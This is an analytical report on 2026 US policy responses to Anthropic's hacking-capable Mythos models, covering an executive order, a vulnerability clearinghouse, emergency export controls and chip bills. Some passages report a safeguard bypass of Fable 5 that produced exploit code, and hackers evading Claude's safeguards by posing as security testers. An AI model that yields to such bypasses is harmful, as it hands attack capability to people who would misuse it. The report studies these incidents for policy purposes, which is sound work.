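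Testing is only an indirect remedy for vulnerable software, and CAISI may not have the capacity to do it well. Kahn notes that its staff may lack access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' expertise in advanced hacking. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a policy analyst who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months, and they question whether CAISI could review them all.

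### Who stopped the draft order, and what changed

IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that government officials were split into three camps over what a more formal policy should do. David Sacks wanted to leave developers alone. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos in case foreign adversaries turned them into weapons. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government early access.

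According to Kahn, the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading model evaluation through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Hassett suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines, and Wiles publicly rebuked him.

Bessent and Wiles's approach formed the basis of a draft order, which Trump was to sign on 21 May in front of the heads of the main AI companies. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. Sacks, who had given up his official post as AI adviser in March, had telephoned the president. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops frontier models, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). PYMNTS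 reported that Musk publicly disputed having pressed Trump to shelve the order. The industry was divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system.

Sacks reportedly objected that a voluntary review might in practice become a licence that every company needed, which would slow down new models, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Trump said that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and an Axios source said that he "just hates regulation". None of these arguments depended much on what Mythos could do, and Sacks had been making similar ones long before it existed.

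Trump also faced pressure to regulate AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 allies had just signed a letter asking the president to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supports such rules, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and he approved a revised text on the evening of 1 June, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed it in private the next day.

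The signed order hardly differed from the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes. The government would get a new model up to 30 days early instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and it would consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of directly. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) also calls the two versions nearly identical. Bessent told a Senate committee that the order had not been scaled back at all (FedScoop, 2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument.

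The cut from 90 days to 30 may even have improved the order's fit, though the order's opponents wanted the cut for other reasons. The signed text places the period before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", the companies that would use it to defend critical systems, though news reports often described it as a period before public release. Under a scheme like Glasswing, those partners could therefore have waited three months while the government had the model to itself. That would have been a large part of the defenders' head start, since Anthropic expected others to match Mythos before long. A shorter period gets the model to the partners sooner but leaves officials less time to test it and protect their own networks.

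### The order's provisions

The full text, which AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, does not name Mythos. Kahn and other reporters nevertheless link the order to it, and the link is easy to believe given its contents and Bessent's part in writing them. A White House fact sheet, White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places it after a series of earlier steps that includes the AI Action Plan and a national cyber strategy of March 2026. Its main provisions compare as follows:

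| Provision | Fit with the danger | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to defend civilian federal networks, and wider access to defensive tools | Close: agencies and local services fix flaws sooner | Existing power, new instructions |
| A Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws | Close, provided that developers write fixes and users install them | New body, familiar task |
| A classified benchmark of models' hacking ability | Indirect: it identifies dangerous models but repairs nothing | Builds on older testing, with a new role for the intelligence agencies |
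| Voluntary early access for the government, up to 30 days | Moderate: it depends on what officials do with the time | Mostly older: an extension of CAISI's agreements |
| More federal cybersecurity hiring, and a search for grant money | Indirect and slow | Existing programmes |
| Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Weak against foreign states | Existing criminal laws |
| No authority for mandatory licensing | None: it limits the response | Older policy |

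The directives come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already had the power to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. The order also directed CISA to help provide defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This choice of beneficiaries is sensible because large technology companies had Mythos from the first day, while a small hospital may have nobody to install updates, let alone search for flaws.

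The clearinghouse addresses duplicate reports of software flaws, a problem that Mythos made much bigger. If dozens of organisations scan the same free software with similar models, they will find many of the same flaws, and the few people who maintain that software will have to read every report. The order therefore told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real and decide which to fix first. The government already ran public databases of software flaws, but the joint scanning and the use of AI were new. The choice of the Treasury to lead was also new but less helpful, and a technology industry source asked Axios what expertise the department had in this area.

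Several agencies develop the benchmark, a set of secret tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes sense because a published test could show hackers what to aim for, and developers could train their models to score well on it. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to every company. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

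A developer may then offer the government early access to a covered model and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. Testing before release goes back to the 2024 agreements, but officials seem to have borrowed the idea of giving defenders a model first from Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme. The government's role in choosing the partners is new, since the companies chose them in those programmes.

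The instruction on prosecutions relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It might deter criminals in the United States, but it would do little about a group like GTG-1002 if its members work for the Chinese state and never travel abroad.

The final provision in the table says only that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models. Congress could still create one, and a president could issue a different order. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues that existing national-security laws offer no obvious basis for making developers hand over their models. If so, the president gave up a power he probably didn't have. The provision was meant to reassure companies,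 but Sacks had objected to a draft that already contained it.

### What the government had produced by August

The order set a deadline of 2 July for most of the defensive work and 1 August for the benchmark, the early-access framework and the hiring. The White House announced the clearinghouse, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after its deadline (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws from several industries. It did not say when this work had started, so the Treasury may have formed the clearinghouse on time and publicised it late. The announcement also gave no figures for flaws received or repaired.

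SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration launched Gold Eagle without specifying several details, including which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data and how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. The question about data is serious because foreign spies would want to steal a central list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power companies.

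Gold Eagle also mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws. It can tell a developer that a flaw is real and urgent, but the developer still has to write the fix and customers still have to install it. Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a lawyer's warning that a bank that reports a flaw could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Legally protecting honest reports, much as the 2015 information-sharing law protects warnings about attacks, would strengthen the scheme.

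Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first. This benefit is modest but real, since an organisation facing thousands of flaws can't fix them all at once. It is too early to judge more than that five weeks after the launch.

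The deadline for the benchmark is much harder to check from outside. The tests are secret, so the public cannot tell whether the benchmark is finished or late unless officials announce that they have finished. Some of the July instructions are hard to check because they are vague. The order directed the Pentagon to "prioritize" the defence of its systems through "appropriate and expeditious action", and it is difficult to imagine evidence that would show the Pentagon had failed to do so.

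### Well-matched defence or a cover for discretion

The main evidence that this was a well-matched response is the text of the order. Every instruction in it concerns hacking, the defence of networks or the assessment of models that can hack. Members at the December 2025 congressional hearing had linked AI-assisted espionage to immigration, data centres and workers' skills, but the order leaves out all three. Its statement of purpose mentions American dominance in AI and the theft of intellectual property, but the order contains no specific instructions on either. Frazier and Rozenshtein regard the government's defence of its own systems as about the least controversial response it could make to a new threat.

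The opposite reading is that officials used Mythos to gain influence over AI companies without asking Congress. Ropes & Gray describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the secret benchmarks and a review period before release. Companies that become trusted partners can secure their products before their competitors see the model, so the power to help choose them is worth a lot of money. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this power would let officials pick winners and losers. In her rebuke to Hassett, Wiles had said in almost the same words that the president does not do this.

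Anthropic's position in the spring suggests that a developer would find it hard to turn the government down without suffering for it. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court and hoping to sell Mythos to federal agencies while the White House was objecting to its list of customers, so it had strong reasons to agree to a voluntary request. Other developers may have had more freedom to refuse, and those with nothing to sell to the government would have had more still.

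But the government had this influence before the order existed. In April it had opposed the expansion of Glasswing with no published standard, no explanation that outsiders could test and no way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has described such back-channel dealings as "opaque and essentially lawless", and Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted him in arguing that cancelling the draft would make such dealings more likely. They reasoned that a written framework limits discretion because it at least sets out who decides and how long the government may keep a model to itself.

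That argument is persuasive about the 30-day limit but less so about the rest. The order doesn't require officials to explain why they put a model above the threshold or left a company off the list of partners, so they could keep making much the same decisions with a firmer official basis. The opposing readings therefore fit different parts of the response. The repair and defence measures match the danger well, though there are doubts about how the Treasury carries them out. The suspicion of discretionary power is somewhat justified for the section on frontier models and most justified for the handling of Mythos in April and May.

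The framework might have settled part of this argument if officials had been able to use it on the next powerful model. But Anthropic released Mythos 5 in early June, almost two months before the framework was due, and the government responded with mandatory export controls. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) describes those weeks as "vibe policymaking", with no clear standard or predictable process.

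## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and the government did not fully withdraw the controls until 30 June.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted participants in Project Glasswing. The report that prompted the order concerned a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order covered both models.

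### From a bypass report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback on the model.

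Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Amodei argued in three calls the next day that the bypass was narrow. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

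Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown, and in theory Americans could have kept using both models. But the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, the order took effect at once, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties.

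### When using a model counts as exporting it

American export law covers machines shipped or technical drawings emailed abroad, and also some transfers within the country. If an engineer in California gives controlled technical data to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law may treat this as an export to China, called a "deemed export".

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person.

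Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that he used a rule about a defined set of countries to restrict people from all countries, without explaining which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

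It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, which normally means revealing something like source code. Fable users receive answers to their requests but never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

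Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of this. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. No court decided the question, because the customer that sued over the order dropped its case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

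The order therefore used an older power in a new way. The Trump administration had itself announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exporting model weights, and the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on 2 June was not due until August. Officials had no procedure ready for a bypass in a model already on sale, so they used the strongest power available.

### Would the ban have stopped foreign spies?

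Lutnick cited the risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had a serious argument, because Fable contained Mythos's hacking ability behind safeguards, and one team had got around part of those safeguards within two days of the launch. A foreign intelligence service would have more time and more reason to try. Anthropic had also acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that somebody would probably eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

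The ban would reduce this danger only if foreign spies are using the models or soon will be, a nationality rule would keep them out, and they lack a good substitute.

There is little public evidence on the first step. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group or how it gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their talks about the controls.

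The nationality rule looks weak because Anthropic already barred anyone in China from using its products, and a spy who can get around that can also lie about their nationality. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers. Applied as written, the rule would mostly have excluded foreigners who were honest about their nationality. The total shutdown did keep spies out of Fable, but only by blocking all users.

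Anthropic tested whether other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. Every model tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Chinese intelligence could therefore have got this particular help from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial stake in the outcome. The tests also show only that Amazon's bypass exposed no capability that other models lacked, and a better bypass might have exposed more.

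How much that matters depends on what the government is trying to control. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two approaches. A government can restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if that ability is available elsewhere. The order fits poorly under the first approach, at least on the evidence in Amazon's report. It fits better under the second, which has an advantage because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, and an administration official said the government did not see the same risk in other models because they fell short of Mythos. By that reasoning, the case for the order depends on what a future bypass might unlock.

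### The experts' letter and the loss to defenders

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had nearly 80 signatories at first and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that freely downloadable Chinese models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools away from the people who repair software. They also asked for an open and scientific way of assessing such risks in future.

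Some signatories worked for companies that use or sell such tools, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they were also best placed to know what defenders had lost. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. If officials treat finding flaws as proof of danger, a developer will have to block much ordinary security work to satisfy them. Stamos thought the government had already set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

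Losing Mythos 5 hurt defenders more, because its users were organisations that Anthropic had chosen to repair important software. The connection to Amazon's report was also weaker, since nobody needed to bypass Fable's safeguards to misuse Mythos. The government worried instead about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the company named in some accounts, said there was no basis for the suspicion.

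A licence requirement for particular foreign organisations would have matched that concern well, and it is close to how BIS normally uses "is informed" letters. American hospitals and banks, and most allied users, would have kept their access.

### The terms of release

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using a model.

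Four days later he withdrew the rest. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The classifier fit the problem better than anything else in the episode because it acted directly on the weakness Amazon had found, though by Anthropic's account that weakness exposed only routine defensive work.

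The other terms went much further. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these two models and future ones. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and its reports on hacking groups before publication. Some of these commitments extended the testing it had done with the government for nearly two years.

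Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) stresses that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so, and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer in the lawsuit, is not a neutral source, but Lutnick's wording supports the point. He reserved the right to act again "should circumstances change".

A report about one bypass had therefore given the government a say in later releases, something it had wanted before anyone found the bypass. The path in the 2 June order is officially voluntary, and at a House hearing in July a Democratic member asked whether officials could make the next developer cooperate. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path (S&P Global, 2026).

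### The dispute with the Pentagon

Many people suspected that the order was punishment for a contract dispute early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American business. The digital-rights group EFF calls those sanctions clear retaliation, but leaves open whether the export controls were also retaliation or a misguided security measure.

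The main reason for suspicion is how Commerce acted. According to Anthropic, officials gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass and stated no specific concern in the letter. The ban was far broader than the rule Lutnick cited, and it did not cover GPT-5.5, although that model could find the same flaws. But alarmed officials with no procedure to follow would probably also act hastily and overreach. The difference in treatment was also brief, since OpenAI released its next models only to a small group on 26 June, at the government's request.

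Several facts suggest that the security concern was real. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to want it punished. Jassy took the warning to Bessent. A source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Bessent as more reasonable about Anthropic than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to the Washington Post report, the growing list of Mythos users had led the National Security Agency to press for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

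Other facts fit either motive. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. If so, officials were probably not planning to sabotage the launch, but one narrow bypass does not adequately explain why they reversed their decision three days later. The quick settlement could mean that Anthropic had removed the danger or that the government had got the concessions it wanted. David Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but he was a participant who had been attacking Anthropic for months.

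Two later court rulings dealt with the Pentagon's sanctions and did not decide why Commerce acted. In August a federal court in California found that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The California ruling makes it more plausible that Commerce retaliated in June, because the court found that the Pentagon had done so a few months earlier, but that case involved different officials and a different decision.

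The government's own evaluations would be far more informative. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for them in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and when it first told Anthropic of its concerns. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Yet Anthropic says that researchers at that centre tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the order must have been based on something else, perhaps the suspected Chinese access.

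Retaliation is possible, but the public record does not prove it. Officials may have been genuinely alarmed and, because they already distrusted Anthropic, slow to believe Amodei when he called the bypass minor. That would explain most of what happened.

### What a warning can cost the company that gives it

Anthropic had supplied much of the argument for the order. In April it had called Mythos too dangerous for general release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay that used Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the threat from frontier models and called for mandatory testing by outsiders. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) suggests that his position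 could have hurt Anthropic in court, since the government had arguably done what he asked, relying on a third party's claims.

Sacks wrote that Anthropic had always said safety must come first and was now putting a consumer product ahead of it. Yann LeCun, who had accused the company of fear-mongering after the espionage disclosure, wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but considered the order a serious politicisation of AI.

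These critics have a point about the political mood, but Amodei had asked for a different power, one limited to four kinds of risk, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic also asked for a clear process set out in statute. The April warning concerned a model without Fable's safeguards, so it can justify withdrawing Fable only if the bypass released the abilities Anthropic had warned about, which the published evidence does not show.

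Other developers may still conclude that candour can hurt them. Anthropic had described its model's dangers in unusual detail, admitted that its safeguards were imperfect and let the government test them before launch, but none of this protected it from the order. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. It could also discourage people who find weaknesses in other companies' models from reporting them. One Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched", and a researcher who finds the next bypass will know that reporting it could take a product away from millions of people.

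Kessler's reply to Congress amounts to imposing consequences for silence as well as for disclosure. That can work when officials already know roughly what a model can do. It is less useful when only the developer has noticed a danger, which is when disclosure is most valuable.

Anthropic continued to disclose risks after the order. It published its account of the bypass, started a programme for outsiders to report other bypasses, and released another report on hacking groups in September. But it had built its reputation on such warnings, and a developer that had never issued any would have less to lose by keeping quiet. The settlement also gives officials more information in private, which may leave them better prepared, but the public will learn of a danger only if Anthropic or the government chooses to publish it.

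## Bills and campaigns that adopted Mythos as an argument

On 11 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, David Feith asked the Senate Banking Committee for a different set of export controls. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) urged senators to pass six bills, most of which would keep advanced computer chips, or the machines that make them, away from China. Feith is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and had worked on Asia and technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council.

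Feith mentioned Mythos twice. Early on, he told senators that it had "underscored both the risks and opportunities" of frontier AI in fields such as hacking, and he paired it with recent news of chip smuggling. Later, answering people who think export controls conflict with light regulation at home, he called Mythos a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking may become and predicted similar moments in biology. Nearly everything else he told the committee concerned China and chips. Hacking was not his subject, and he never explained how any of the six bills would reduce it, so anyone who wants to treat the bills as a response to Mythos has to work out the connection themselves.

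### Five older bills and a new one

The package's central bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced on 18 December 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025). Three of the package's other bills are older. Representative Mike Lawler of New York introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2024. By September 2024, senators had put the Chip EQUIP Act into a package of amendments to the defence bill, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024). Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025.

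House sponsors introduced the MATCH Act, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April 2026, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos. A draft, U.S. Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026), is dated 27 March. The White House's AI Action Plan had already set out the bill's aim in July 2025, when it called for allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

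Five of the six bills predate the Mythos announcement. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the sixth, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April, eight days after the announcement.

Mythos probably had little influence on even the sixth. The reasons given in U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) all concern distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported this threat. A cosponsor, John Moolenaar, tied his work on the subject to a report his House Select Committee on China had published earlier in April.

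The table shows what each bill does and how it might reduce hacking. The news about the defence bill comes from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

| Bill | First introduced | What it does | Possible steps to less AI-enabled hacking | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH | December 2025 | Bans exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and other adversaries, and lets Congress object to sales of the next tier | China has fewer chips, its developers take longer to match Mythos, and defenders repair flaws in the meantime | Congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the annual defence bill |
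| MATCH | April 2026, five days before Mythos | Presses allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips | The same, but through chips that China would otherwise make for itself in later years | Agreed for the defence bill in a softer form |
| Remote Access Security | 2024 | Lets the Commerce Department control the renting of advanced chips over the internet | Chinese developers cannot replace missing chips with rented ones abroad | Similar language agreed for the defence bill |
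| Chip Security | May 2025 | Makes companies track where their advanced chips are | Officials catch or deter smugglers, so fewer chips reach China | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft | April 2026, eight days after Mythos | Lists foreigners who copy American models and allows sanctions against them | Fewer rivals acquire a model's hacking ability by copying it | Passed a House committee, but not among the bills agreed for the defence bill |
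| Chip EQUIP | 2024 | Denies federal money for chipmaking equipment from foreign adversaries | None apparent | Not among the bills agreed for the defence bill |

The model-theft bill addresses the danger most directly, because it tries to stop a hacking ability from spreading, but it would work slowly. The State Department would have 180 days to identify who was copying American models. A committee of officials would then decide whether to put the culprits on the Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign organisations, and the president could impose sanctions but would not have to. The bill would also do more for models on general sale than for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. A foreign laboratory would have had few chances to query Mythos Preview on the scale needed to copy it.

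Chip EQUIP has the weakest connection to Mythos. Feith describes it as a basic precaution for factories that taxpayers support, which it may well be, but buying an American chip factory's tools from an ally does nothing to stop a hacker with a capable model.

### How fewer chips could mean fewer hackers

The other four bills share one serious argument. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of advanced chips, and so does running many copies of it at once, as someone searching thousands of programs for flaws would want to do. If China's developers can't get enough chips, they will reach Mythos's level later, and American and allied defenders can use the extra time to repair their software. Project Glasswing rests on the same reasoning, but Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by holding back its own model, while the bills would do so by slowing China's developers.

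Feith has good evidence for the early steps of his argument. He told the committee that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. He cited an estimate that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which campaigns for chip controls, but leaders of Chinese AI companies including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also complained that they are short of advanced chips.

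American policy could greatly affect this shortage. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, after normally refusing them. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, calculates that the new rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalents. That is about twice what China's own factories were likely to produce in 2026, and enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time.

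The bills also complement each other, as Feith stressed. An export ban is easy to get around if smugglers can move chips through Malaysia, or if a Chinese company can rent them in a data centre in Virginia. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power there. OVERWATCH alone would not stop this smuggling, which the Chip Security Act is meant to prevent.

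### What chip limits would leave untouched

The main problem is timing. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that China was about six months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Defenders needed their head start in the months after April 2026, and eight months later Congress had not passed any of the chip bills. Even if a bill passed, China would keep the chips it already had. Restrictions on chipmaking machines would take even longer to affect the supply, so the MATCH Act could hardly affect the first Chinese model to equal Mythos.

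A supporter can answer that more dangerous models than Mythos are coming, and that chip limits will matter for those. This is a reasonable argument and probably the strongest version of the case. But it is about the future of AI in general, and Mythos is only an illustration. Feith could have made it just as well in March.

Many hackers also don't need their own chips. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude on Anthropic's computers, so none of the four chip bills would have hindered it. The bills would do equally little about criminals who download a free model and run it on ordinary rented machines, or about a government that steals an American model.

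In some respects, OVERWATCH adds less protection than the headline figures suggest. Its outright ban covers Blackwells and other chips more powerful than the H200, and President Trump had already said that Blackwells should not go to China. The Senate Banking Committee's press release *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) describes that part of the bill as writing Trump's prohibition into law. This has some value because a statute is harder to reverse than a president's promise, and Trump has repeatedly changed his mind about weaker chips. But Khawam's 900,000 chips are H200s, and for those the bill mainly gives Congress 30 days' notice of a sale and the chance to vote against it.

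The bill copies that power from the rules on arms sales. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under those rules to block a sale, and none has succeeded because the president can veto them. The version of the bill he describes would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. Those measures would have done more than the votes to limit H200 exports, at least for a while.

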